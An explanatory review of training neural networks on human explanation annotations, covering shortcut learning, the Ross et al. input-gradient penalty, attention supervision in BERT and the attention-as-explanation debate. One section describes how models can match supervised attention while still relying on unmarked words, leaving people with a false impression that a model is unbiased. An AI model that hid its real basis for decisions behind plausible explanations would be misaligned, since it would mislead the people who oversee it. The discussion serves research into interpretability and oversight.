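# Training neural networks with human attention and explanation annotations, and the limits of judging one example at a time

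## Supervising a model's reasons as well as its answers

Most neural networks that classify things learn from examples that people have labelled, such as an image labelled "cat" or a film review labelled "positive". The person who assigns a label usually knows more than it records, such as which part of the image shows the cat or which sentence reveals the reviewer's opinion. Since the 2000s, researchers have collected some of this knowledge and trained models on it. They collect it as explanation annotations, which are marks or texts that identify the evidence that supports an answer or that a model should ignore. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field under the name explanation-guided learning. (XAI, or explainable AI, is the study of methods for showing how a model reached its output.) Other researchers call much the same thing explanation supervision, attention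 supervision or learning from explanation.

Researchers usually supervise a model's reasons because a network can learn the wrong thing from labels that are all correct. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a grey square, four pixels by four, to a randomly chosen corner of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The square's brightness depended on the digit in the training images (255 for a 0, 230 for a 1, and so on down to 30 for a 9) but was random in the test images. A network could therefore get every training image right from the square alone. The one they trained did rely on the square, and its accuracy was 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had also learned something about the digits. The square is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data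 but is not part of the intended task.

Correct labels cannot rule this out because of how training works. A network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an image, it outputs a probability for each of the ten digits, and the label is the digit that a person says is there. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. A common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit, added up over the training images. It is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it, shifting all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeating this many thousands of times.

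The loss depends on the images only through the ten output probabilities. If one network uses the pen strokes and another uses the square in the corner, but both give the same probabilities on every training image, they have the same loss. More labelled images from the same source do not help, because they contain the square as well. Which rule a network learns then depends on other things, such as which is easier to reach from the starting weights. Ross and his co-authors also made tiny coloured images that can be classified equally well by a rule about the corner pixels or a rule about the top row. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training.

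The problem also occurs in real data. Ross and colleagues cite a model, described by Caruana and co-authors in 2015, that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients and assigned lower risk to those with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, which improved their recorded outcomes. Even if every label in that dataset were accurate, it would be dangerous to use this rule to decide whom to treat first.

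### Seeing what a network relies on

Researchers can inspect a network with the same kind of calculation used to train it, by holding the weights fixed and computing how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These values, one per pixel, make up the input gradient, which is one kind of attribution map. An attribution map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. Another way to produce one is to cover parts of the input and record how the output changes. LIME, a well-known tool that works this way, fits a simple model to the results from many altered copies of one input. Training on explanations requires computing one for each annotated example many times, so speed matters. In rough timings by Ross and colleagues, LIME took about 1.5 seconds for a digit image and the input gradient took about 0.00005 seconds.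 But the gradient describes only small changes, and when a network gives one answer a probability near 1, the gradient can be close to zero even at pixels that matter.

Many networks, including those behind today's language models, also contain attention layers, which mix information from different positions of the input. Attention weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set the proportions of the mixture. For "the plot was dull", a layer might give 0.7 to "dull" and divide the other 0.3 among the remaining words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against reading these weights directly as an attribution map. They treat the idea that attention is interpretable by design as a claim to verify like any other, and several studies of language-processing models had already cast doubt on it.

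### What people can mark

In text, the simplest explanation annotation is a highlight. For example, an annotator might label a film review as positive and highlight the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film. The highlighted part of the input is called a rationale. In images, a rationale may be a box drawn around the relevant object or a mask that follows its outline pixel by pixel. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a radiologist who diagnoses cancer from a scan can outline the suspicious lesion. Clicking on the relevant spot takes less effort than drawing a box or mask but gives less information. Eye-tracking takes even less effort, because a device records where people look while they do the task, but people also look at things that turn out not to matter.

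All of these can reduce to a yes or no for each word or pixel. A mask, for example, doesn't show how much the network should depend on each pixel inside it. An importance ranking carries more information, since the annotator orders words or regions from most to least relevant. Attribution maps also contain graded scores, and Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between yes-or-no human marks and continuous model scores among the field's main technical difficulties.

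Written reasons can convey information that highlights cannot. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, give a multiple-choice question about what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The correct option is "full of air", and the annotator's reason is that air cannot stay in any object with a hole in it. The question does not state this fact, so there is nothing to highlight. Some datasets combine the two forms, with written reasons that refer to particular words of the input.

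All of these marks are prone to error. A roughly drawn outline can leave out part of an object. People also disagree about what a piece of evidence shows. When two people annotated the same film reviews, one marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive verdict, and the other marked part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one. Hartmann and Sonntag also relay a concern that someone who can give the right label may still give a bad explanation, since explaining takes deeper knowledge than labelling.

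Annotators can mark either what matters in an input or what the network should ignore. To mark the grey square as irrelevant, an annotator has to know that it is there and that it might mislead the network, which is difficult for shortcuts nobody has noticed. Marking the digit only requires being able to read it, but leaves unclear whether the unmarked parts are irrelevant. Annotators of film reviews are often told to stop once they have marked enough, so plenty of useful text stays unmarked, and a training method that treats all unmarked text as irrelevant discards evidence.

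Specifying what a network should ignore is easier than specifying what it should use. Ross and colleagues considered either increasing input gradients at relevant pixels or decreasing them at irrelevant ones, and chose the second. The target at an irrelevant pixel is zero, whereas nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant pixel should be, and in a confident network it should often be small.

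### The general objective

Most methods add a second term to the loss. In the form that Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, take from Gao and colleagues, with slightly different letters, gradient descent lowers

total loss = prediction loss( f(X), Y ) + λ × explanation loss( g(f, X, Y), E )

X stands for the inputs and Y for their labels. The network is f, so f(X) is its output and the first term is the ordinary loss described above. The explainer, g, is a method that takes the network, the input and the label and returns an attribution map. E is the human explanation annotation. The explanation loss measures how far the map and the annotation disagree, for instance by adding up the differences between their scores for each word. λ (lambda) is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much this disagreement counts relative to wrong answers.

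The explainer usually has to be differentiable, because gradient descent uses information about how a small change in each weight would alter the map. Common choices are input gradients, attention weights and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of the later layers of an image network. Gao and colleagues add a third term that needs no annotation and rewards some general property of explanations, such as focusing on few parts of the input.

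For the digits with grey squares, E is a grid with a 1 at each of the square's sixteen pixels and a 0 everywhere else. The explanation loss is the sum of the squared gradients at those sixteen pixels, where each gradient is that of the summed logarithms of the ten output probabilities with respect to the pixel. Images without annotations contribute nothing to this term, so a team can annotate part of a dataset and train on all of it.

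Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while setting it far too high makes the prediction loss count for so little that the network does no better than guessing. Engineers normally choose such settings by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out validation data. But validation data from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcut, so this method favors the wrong value. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are roughly equal in size. In most of their experiments that meant a value of 1,000, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

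### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The second term works only if the attribution map reflects what the network is doing. Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in work on annotation usually means how closely it matches what a person would mark. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output.

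The corner square shows how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. If a network relies on the square, an attribution map that highlights it is faithful but implausible, because no person would mark that spot as the reason an image shows a 7. A map that highlighted the pen strokes would seem plausible to nearly everyone but would misrepresent the network. In experiments with a coloured corner square, Dembinsky and colleagues found that some explanations of ordinary, shortcut-reliant networks scored well on a test of faithfulness because they highlighted the square. Which property matters more depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

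E records what a person would mark, so the explanation loss falls as the map becomes more plausible. Ross and colleagues state the assumption they need, which is that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour *if* the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. Experiments are needed to test whether this condition holds, and whether it still holds once the map itself is being trained. More human annotation cannot settle this, because people do not know what the network's reasoning is. If they did, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need an explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can differ between tasks and models; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*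 (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### From film reviews to a field

Supervising a model's reasons is an older idea than the current generation of neural networks. The earliest study in Hartmann and Sonntag's overview dates from 2004. The term "annotator rationales" comes from *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), in which Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed that annotators should indicate why an answer is correct as well as what it is. They argued that highlighting the relevant words helps with credit assignment, because any of the hundreds of words in a review might be responsible for its label, and a learner otherwise needs many examples to find out which ones are.

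One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 film reviews, about eight or nine in each. The classifier was a support vector machine that gave every word a weight and added up the weights. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without that phrase and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of the reviews, accuracy was 91.7%.

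Adding highlights roughly doubled the time per review for most of the annotators who were timed, so the same hours might have been better spent labelling more reviews. In a rough comparison from the published figures, training on 800 reviews with highlights gave 89.3% accuracy, against 88.5% for 1,600 without. That favours highlighting, but a gap of less than one percentage point on a test set of 200 reviews is weak evidence. Relying on rationales alone also looks risky, because in the same study a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on everything *except* them.

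Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the deleted-phrase copies with a statistical model of how an annotator who knows the right rule chooses what to highlight, so that each highlight becomes evidence about the rule. One reason for wanting an alternative was that deletion suits text better than images. If someone marks the crossing lines that distinguish an 8 from a 0, painting those pixels white or black creates new shapes. The input-gradient penalty of 2017 avoids this problem because it alters no pixels. By 2024, when Gao and colleagues published their survey, researchers had applied explanation annotations to image recognition, text classification and answering questions about pictures, mostly with encouraging results. Comparisons between methods had not kept pace with the new methods. In 2022, Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies of language tasks that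 compared different ways of using explanations.

### Human feedback and scalable oversight

Developers more often supervise language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs for the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score outputs in place of a person. The developers then train the main model to produce outputs that score well.

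RLHF and explanation annotation are both forms of per-example oversight, in which a person judges or annotates individual inputs, outputs or steps. Both therefore face a problem that researchers call scalable oversight, a term with two definitions that are easy to confuse. Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), used it to mean making good use of limited supervision. Thoroughly evaluating everything a system does would take too many resources, so the system learns mostly from a substitute that is easier to obtain, with the full evaluation available only occasionally. In one version, the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the term similarly, as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth. Highlighting reasons is an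 attempt at scalable oversight in this sense, since Zaidan and colleagues hoped to get more learning out of each annotator's time.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A larger budget does not solve that problem, because the annotator may not know which answer is right, let alone which evidence supports it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) groups the cost of frequent human evaluation with the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour, such as summarising whole books. Some later work does not assume a human supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

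## Training attention weights to match human marks

In a model with attention layers, the attention weights can serve as the attribution map in an explanation loss. The model already computes these weights, so the method is easy to implement. But it changes what the model relies on only if the weights are closely tied to the output, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they are.

### From marked words to a loss

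Most of the systems below use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its relatives. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a classification token at the front. Every token has a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates the vectors by mixing in information from other tokens. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the classification token's vector into a prediction. Researchers therefore usually take the attention weights that set how much the classification token draws from each of the other tokens, and train those to match human marks.

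To calculate these weights, the layer computes a query vector for the classification token and a key vector for every token. The score of a token is the dot product of the query and that token's key, scaled by a constant. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the attention weight of token i is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The layer then multiplies a third vector for each token, the value vector, by the token's weight and adds up the results.

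Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate heads that have their own queries, keys and values. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 sets of weights to choose from. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) chose the final layer because it gave better results than earlier ones. It supervised that layer's heads one at a time to see which benefited most, and found that supervising the best three worked better than supervising all twelve. Heads can have different roles, so pushing them all in the same direction may do harm. The choice mattered less in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025), which used head 7 of layer 8. The other heads in that layer gave similar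 results, as did averaging the heads of any layer from 6 to 11.

People mark words, so the marks have to be converted to tokens. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) counts all of a word's tokens as marked if a person marked any part of the word. When several people annotated the same text, Eilertsen and colleagues keep a token if at least half of those who gave a rationale selected it. Stacey and colleagues also convert written reasons, by marking every input word that appears in the reason, except very common words such as "the". The result is a mask with a 1 for each marked token and a 0 for every other token.

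Attention weights sum to one, so they cannot match a mask that contains several 1s. The usual solution is to divide the mask by the number of marked tokens. For a text of four tokens with the second and third marked, the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) becomes the target (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). This treats the marked tokens as equally important, although the annotator did not compare their importance.

Suppose that the model's weights for this text are (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). One way to measure the disagreement is to square the difference at each word and take the average:

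mean squared error = (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.03

This error falls to zero when the weights equal the target. Stacey and colleagues use the sum of the squares, 0.12, instead of the average. Eilertsen and colleagues skip the division and compare the weights directly with the 0/1 mask, which gives an error of 0.205 in the example. The best possible weights are still (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), but their error is 0.125.

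The alternative is cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithms of the weights on the marked words:

cross-entropy = −ln 0.2 − ln 0.6 = 2.12

Its minimum is 1.39, again at (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The unmarked words do not appear in the formula, but increasing the total weight of the marked words leaves less for the others.

The two losses differ most when the model gives a marked word almost no weight. If the weights were (0.1, 0.01, 0.79, 0.1), the mean squared error would rise only from 0.03 to 0.09, while the cross-entropy would more than double, to 4.84. Such a large penalty makes sense if every mark is reliable, but less sense if annotators mark generously. Both losses also penalise an uneven split between marked words. In the original example, gradient descent on either loss would lower the score of the third word, even though a person marked it, because its weight of 0.6 is above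 the target.

The last step is to add this term to the classification loss. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the classification loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. With the summed squares and a λ of 1, which Stacey and colleagues used for BERT, the total is 0.22 + 0.12 = 0.34. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) instead take a weighted average, with 0.3 on the attention loss and 0.7 on the classification loss. With cross-entropy as the attention loss, the total for this example is 0.3 × 2.12 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.79. The marks are needed only in training, so the model gets the text alone at test time.

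### Better results on unseen datasets

Stacey and colleagues applied attention supervision to natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For example, a premise that describes a dog swimming contradicts a hypothesis that says a dog is asleep in bed. Models can often use a well-known shortcut in this task, predicting the label from the wording of the hypothesis alone.

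They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset, for which annotators had highlighted words and written reasons. They then tested it on SNLI and on several datasets it had not been trained on. As a control, they trained a version with shuffled targets, which pushed the attention weights in the same way, but toward arbitrary words. The table gives accuracy in percent; the ordinary and supervised figures are averages over 25 training runs.

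| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Human marks | Shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard (pairs that a hypothesis-only model got wrong) | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MultiNLI (a separate dataset) | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS (pairs on which simple grammatical rules of thumb fail) | 56.8 | 58.4 | – |
| ANLI (pairs designed to be difficult for models) | 31.8 | 31.4 | – |

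The gains are all small. Those on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MultiNLI are statistically significant, but the gain on HANS is not after correcting for the number of tests. On ANLI, neither version did better than guessing among three labels. The control is the most informative part of the experiment. Human marks raised accuracy and shuffled marks lowered it, whereas the choice of marked words would not matter if the attention weights had no connection to the model's predictions.

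The model also attended more to the premise. With all twelve heads supervised, 51% of the classification token's attention went to the premise and the separator after it, up from 23%. When the researchers supervised only three heads in the final layer, the premise's share in the layer before it also rose, from 31% to 55%, although no loss applied to that layer.

Earlier attempts to use the same explanations had mostly failed to improve accuracy. One system that combined four models gained one percentage point on SNLI but lost 0.85 points on MultiNLI. Human marks also helped a stronger model less, raising the SNLI accuracy of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, by only 0.1 points. The benefit seems to depend on the task as well, since the VisFIS paper, which presents a method for models that answer questions about images, found attention supervision ineffective in its setting.

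### Two recent systems for detecting hate speech

Recent work has concentrated on hate speech, where moderators may have to justify removing a post. Supervised Rational Attention (Eilertsen and colleagues, November 2025) trained BERT on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English posts that annotators had labelled normal, offensive or hateful. The attention loss applies only to offensive or hateful posts that have a human rationale. Normal posts contribute only to the classification loss. They have no words to mark, so their mask would be all zeros, and the squared error against that mask is lowest when attention is spread evenly over all the words. Including them in the attention loss would therefore train the model towards a pattern that annotators never asked for.

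The supervised weights matched human marks much better. The researchers counted an explanation as a match if the words chosen by both the model and the annotators made up more than half of the words chosen by either. On a score from 0 to 1 based on these matches, their system reached 0.54, against 0.13 for the attention of ordinary BERT and 0.22 for the best earlier system. Classification hardly changed. Its macro F1, an average over the three classes that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.682, compared with 0.674 for ordinary BERT and 0.699 for the best competitor. When the researchers varied the strength of the attention loss from 0 to 100, agreement with the human marks rose steadily, while the classification score moved up and down between 0.67 and 0.69.

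The researchers describe the new explanations as more faithful, but their test results are mixed. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.417 on average, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT. If the model had come to depend more on those words, the drop should have been larger. Another test, which gives the model only the highlighted words, favoured the supervised version. The supervised model also scored higher than ordinary BERT at detecting toxic posts about identity groups, at 0.835 against 0.757. However, the researchers' model scored 0.817 with the attention loss switched off, so most of that advantage did not come from the human marks.

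Rehman and colleagues published X-MuTeST in January 2026, together with word-level rationales for posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. In the first of two training stages, which lasts three passes through the data, the model learns from human rationales with the cross-entropy loss. Posts without hate speech have no marked words, so their attention loss is zero.

In the second stage, the model generates the targets. It processes each word, pair of words and run of three words as if it were a whole post, and the researchers record how far each output differs from the output for the full post. A word's score is a weighted average of these differences over the fragments that contain it. The five highest-scoring words become the new target, or the top half if the post has fewer than ten words. The weight on the attention loss rises from 0.3 to 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the language. Under the published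 formula, a word that produces the full post's output on its own gets a low score as a single word, although it would seem to be the most important one.

Accuracy, in percent, rose at both steps:

| Language | Labels only | With human rationales | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 86.0 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| Hindi | 85.4 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| English | 83.1 | 84.3 | 86.0 |

The Hindi test set has about 900 posts, so the gain from human rationales there amounts to roughly five posts. The gain from the second stage is larger but harder to interpret. Rehman and colleagues show that removing either stage lowers performance, but they have no control with shuffled targets like the one in the SNLI experiment, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. Unlike human marks, the second stage's targets come from the model, so they may reinforce a shortcut the model already relies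 on.

One of their results does suggest that training on human rationales affected the classifier itself. Removing the words identified by LIME, which does not use attention, lowered confidence by 0.74 in the ordinary English model and by 0.80 in the one trained on rationales. The pattern was the same in the other two languages. But a model that starts out more confident has more confidence to lose, so this result is only suggestive.

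### The dispute over attention as explanation

The case against reading attention weights as an explanation comes mainly from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). They found that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as input gradients and the effect of leaving the word out. They then changed the attention weights in trained models, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They could usually find such weights easily. They argued that if a model gives the same answer whether its attention is on "brilliant" or on "and", a map that highlights "brilliant" does not explain the answer.

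Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion from similar experiments. They found that larger weights tended to go with larger effects on the prediction, but gradient-based rankings predicted those effects better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention agreed only weakly with other measures, but objected to how Jain and Wallace had altered the weights. A trained model calculates its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text. Film reviews in one dataset averaged 179 tokens, which left a lot of freedom to find weights that gave the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

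They therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as an ordinary model while using different attention. This worked on film reviews, where the new model's F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed by 0.62 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. In identifying diabetes from hospital records, a moderate change in attention did not lower the score, but a change about as large as the one for film reviews lowered it from 0.775 to 0.690.

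A further test showed that the ordinary weights contained useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler model that processes each word separately and made it use attention weights supplied from outside. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to be different. The ordinary weights also did better on two of the other three tasks, but there was no difference on the anaemia task.

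If Jain and Wallace are right, a model could satisfy the attention loss by rearranging weights that have little effect on its answers, and the human marks would improve only the attention map. If Wiegreffe and Pinter are right, the attention component learns something real about which words matter, which gives some reason to expect that human marks could improve it. But their own experiment also supports Jain and Wallace's view. They trained their second model as in attention supervision, by adding an attention term to a loss on its predictions, but the term rewarded distance from the original weights instead of closeness to human marks. On film reviews, this changed the attention drastically but barely changed the predictions.

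Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the papers that followed and found that the answer varied with the task and the type of network. In some recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence, attention explained the model's output poorly when the input was a single text but better when the model had to compare two texts, as in natural language inference. That fits the positive SNLI result, although the finding about single texts did not carry over to networks like BERT. The review recommends supervised attention as a way to make explanations plausible as well as faithful, though the supervision itself guarantees only plausibility.

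The dispute continues, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation and tests this explanation by deleting the sentences with the most attention.

### How information gets around the supervised weights

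A network can match the human marks in its supervised heads and still use words that nobody marked, because those heads are a small part of the network. Supervised Rational Attention constrains one head out of 144. Information about an unmarked word can still reach the classification token through the other heads in the same layer or through a different layer. Each layer also adds its output to its input, so information that reached the classification token in earlier layers passes through the supervised layer regardless of the attention weights there.

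Marked positions can carry information about unmarked words too. By the eighth layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information from the rest of the text, which the previous seven layers have mixed in. Suppose a model has learned to treat the name of a religious group as a sign of hate speech, and annotators marked only an insult later in the sentence. Earlier layers can copy information about the name into the insult's vector. The supervised head then puts all its weight on the insult, matching the annotators' marks, but the name still affects the prediction.

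Even within one head, the weights show only part of the calculation. Each token contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, and these vectors differ in length. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. A model can therefore reduce the weight on an unmarked word and compensate by enlarging its value vector. Some changes in the weights also have no effect on the head's output. If two tokens have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing, and in long texts many more complicated combinations of changes cancel out. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists corrections that account for the length of the vectors or remove the part of the weights that has no effect.

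The link between attention and predictions is even looser in X-MuTeST. Its published formula calculates "attention" by comparing each token's vector with the classification token's vector, instead of using the weights with which the network mixes information. The loss can therefore affect predictions only indirectly, by changing vectors that the classifier also depends on.

Models can use such routes. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and co-authors penalised attention to gendered words in models that relied on those words. The words disappeared from the attention maps, but the models kept using them, and people who saw the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

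Agreement with human marks can improve without any change to the classifier. Mihaila froze BERT, so its predictions could not change, and trained a tiny separate network to predict human marks from BERT's attention weights. On HateXplain, the network's explanations scored 0.47 for agreement with annotators, compared with 0.40 for the best of thirteen other methods. Bibal and colleagues suggest supervising only the part of attention that affects a head's output. This would prevent a model from satisfying the loss with attention changes that cancel out in that output, but information could still travel through the other heads and the earlier layers.

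## Penalising reliance on the wrong inputs, and editing the inputs

A network can satisfy an attention loss while information about unmarked words still reaches its output through other heads or earlier layers. Input gradients avoid this weakness because they measure how the output responds to an input through all of the network's paths. Ross and colleagues trained networks to have small gradients at features that people marked as irrelevant. Other researchers have used gradients to encourage reliance on marked evidence, or used the marks to edit the training inputs.

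### The "right for the right reasons" loss

For one training example, the loss of Ross and colleagues is

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ ( Aⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xⱼ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first two terms are added up over all the training examples, while the third appears once.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

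The second term is the explanation loss. Aⱼ is 1 if a person marked the input feature xⱼ as irrelevant and 0 if not, so unmarked features drop out of the sum. Aⱼ multiplies the gradient, with respect to xⱼ, of the summed log probabilities of the classes. Squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally. Training on this term requires differentiating twice, because the term already contains a gradient.

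The third term adds up the squares of the network's weights, θᵢ. It discourages large weights in general and is common in training without annotations.

Each example has its own marks. A single list of irrelevant pixels for the whole dataset would not work for the digits with grey squares, since the square can be in any corner and a corner may contain part of a pen stroke. The method penalises the use of marked features instead of deleting them, because human marks are imprecise. If someone accidentally marks a useful pixel, the network can still use it, but with a penalty.

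Suppose a classifier has two input features, both equal to 1. The first is real evidence, and the second is a shortcut that always has the same value as the first in the training data. A logistic classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get s, and gives the correct class a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Weights of 1 and 3 give s = 4, as do weights of 4 and 0. Both classifiers therefore give the correct class a probability of 0.982 and have a label loss of 0.018, although the one with weights of 1 and 3 relies mostly on the shortcut and the other ignores it.

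Now suppose that a person marks the second feature as irrelevant. If p is the probability of the correct class and w₂ is the weight of the second feature, the gradient of log p is w₂(1 − p) and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −w₂p. They add up to w₂(1 − 2p). The penalty, before multiplying by λ₁, is therefore

weights (1, 3): (3 × (1 − 2 × 0.982))² = 8.36

weights (4, 0): (0 × (1 − 2 × 0.982))² = 0

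The explanation loss distinguishes between two classifiers that fit the label equally well. The third term would have favoured the first classifier, which relies on the shortcut, because its squared weights add up to 10, compared with 16 for the second. If the shortcut fails in a new example, so that the second feature is −1, the first classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.119, while the second still gives it 0.982.

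The example also shows why the penalty uses logarithms. The gradient of the probability is w₂p(1 − p), which is 0.053 for the first classifier. Its square is 0.003, about 3,000 times smaller than the logarithmic penalty of 8.36, because a confident classifier's probability barely responds to small changes in the input. Ross and colleagues found that the logarithmic version worked best in practice. With two classes, however, a completely uncertain prediction incurs no penalty, however large the weight on the shortcut, because 1 − 2p is zero when p is 0.5.

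The same classifier shows why Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients at relevant features instead. With weights of 4 and 0, the gradient of the probability with respect to the first feature is 0.071. With weights of 8 and 0, the classifier depends more strongly on the right feature, but the gradient falls to 0.003 because the prediction is closer to certain. A reward for large gradients would therefore favour the less confident classifier. If logarithms are used, the size of the gradient rises from 3.9 to 8.0 and keeps growing with the weight, so there is no obvious point at which it is large enough.

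### Tests with shortcuts that the researchers had planted

Ross and colleagues call the digits with grey squares Decoy MNIST. When they marked the square in every training image and added the penalty, test accuracy rose from 55% to 96%, even though the squares were still in the images. The same kind of network reached 96% on ordinary MNIST.

They got a similar result with a table of numbers. They took 100 records of breast tumours and attached measurements of an iris flower to each, so that the species of iris matched the diagnosis. An ordinary network classified 92% of the test records correctly, but only 81% once the researchers removed the iris measurements. A network penalised during training for relying on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

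The researchers used the tiny coloured images to test whether annotations could move a network from one valid rule to another. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all differ in colour, while in the other class neither is true. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough if every batch included some of them. Gradient descent usually calculates each update from a small batch, here 256 images, so if 50 annotated images are scattered through a large dataset, many batches contain none.

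Marks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised reliance on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, while training on labels alone took almost 10,000. But penalising reliance on the corners lowered accuracy when there were few images. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can all differ in colour in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

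In all of these tests, the researchers had created the shortcut themselves, so they could mark exactly the right pixels in every image, and they had a test set in which the shortcut no longer worked. The results show that the penalty can remove a known shortcut, but not that annotators would have found it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a review of the field, treats finding the shortcut as a necessary first step.

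Someone must also be able to mark the shortcut in the input. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), a paper on software that grades spoken English, points out that gradient penalties and similar methods work only when the shortcut is an explicit input to the model. A grey square meets this condition, but an accent would not, because it runs through the whole recording and no single number in the input represents it.

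Even a correct mark doesn't determine what the network will use instead. In the coloured images, the only alternative to the corner rule was another valid rule. In real data, the alternative could be another shortcut. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier work in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows which features to mark. They train a network, find the features where its gradients are largest, mark those as irrelevant and train a second network. Repeating this produces a series of networks that reach similar accuracy in different ways. An expert then chooses between them, which would mean judging a few networks instead of marking thousands of images. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the ordinary baseline without any human marks. Some later networks went back to using the squares, so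 the expert still has to recognise when a network relies on the wrong features.

### Ranking the right regions first

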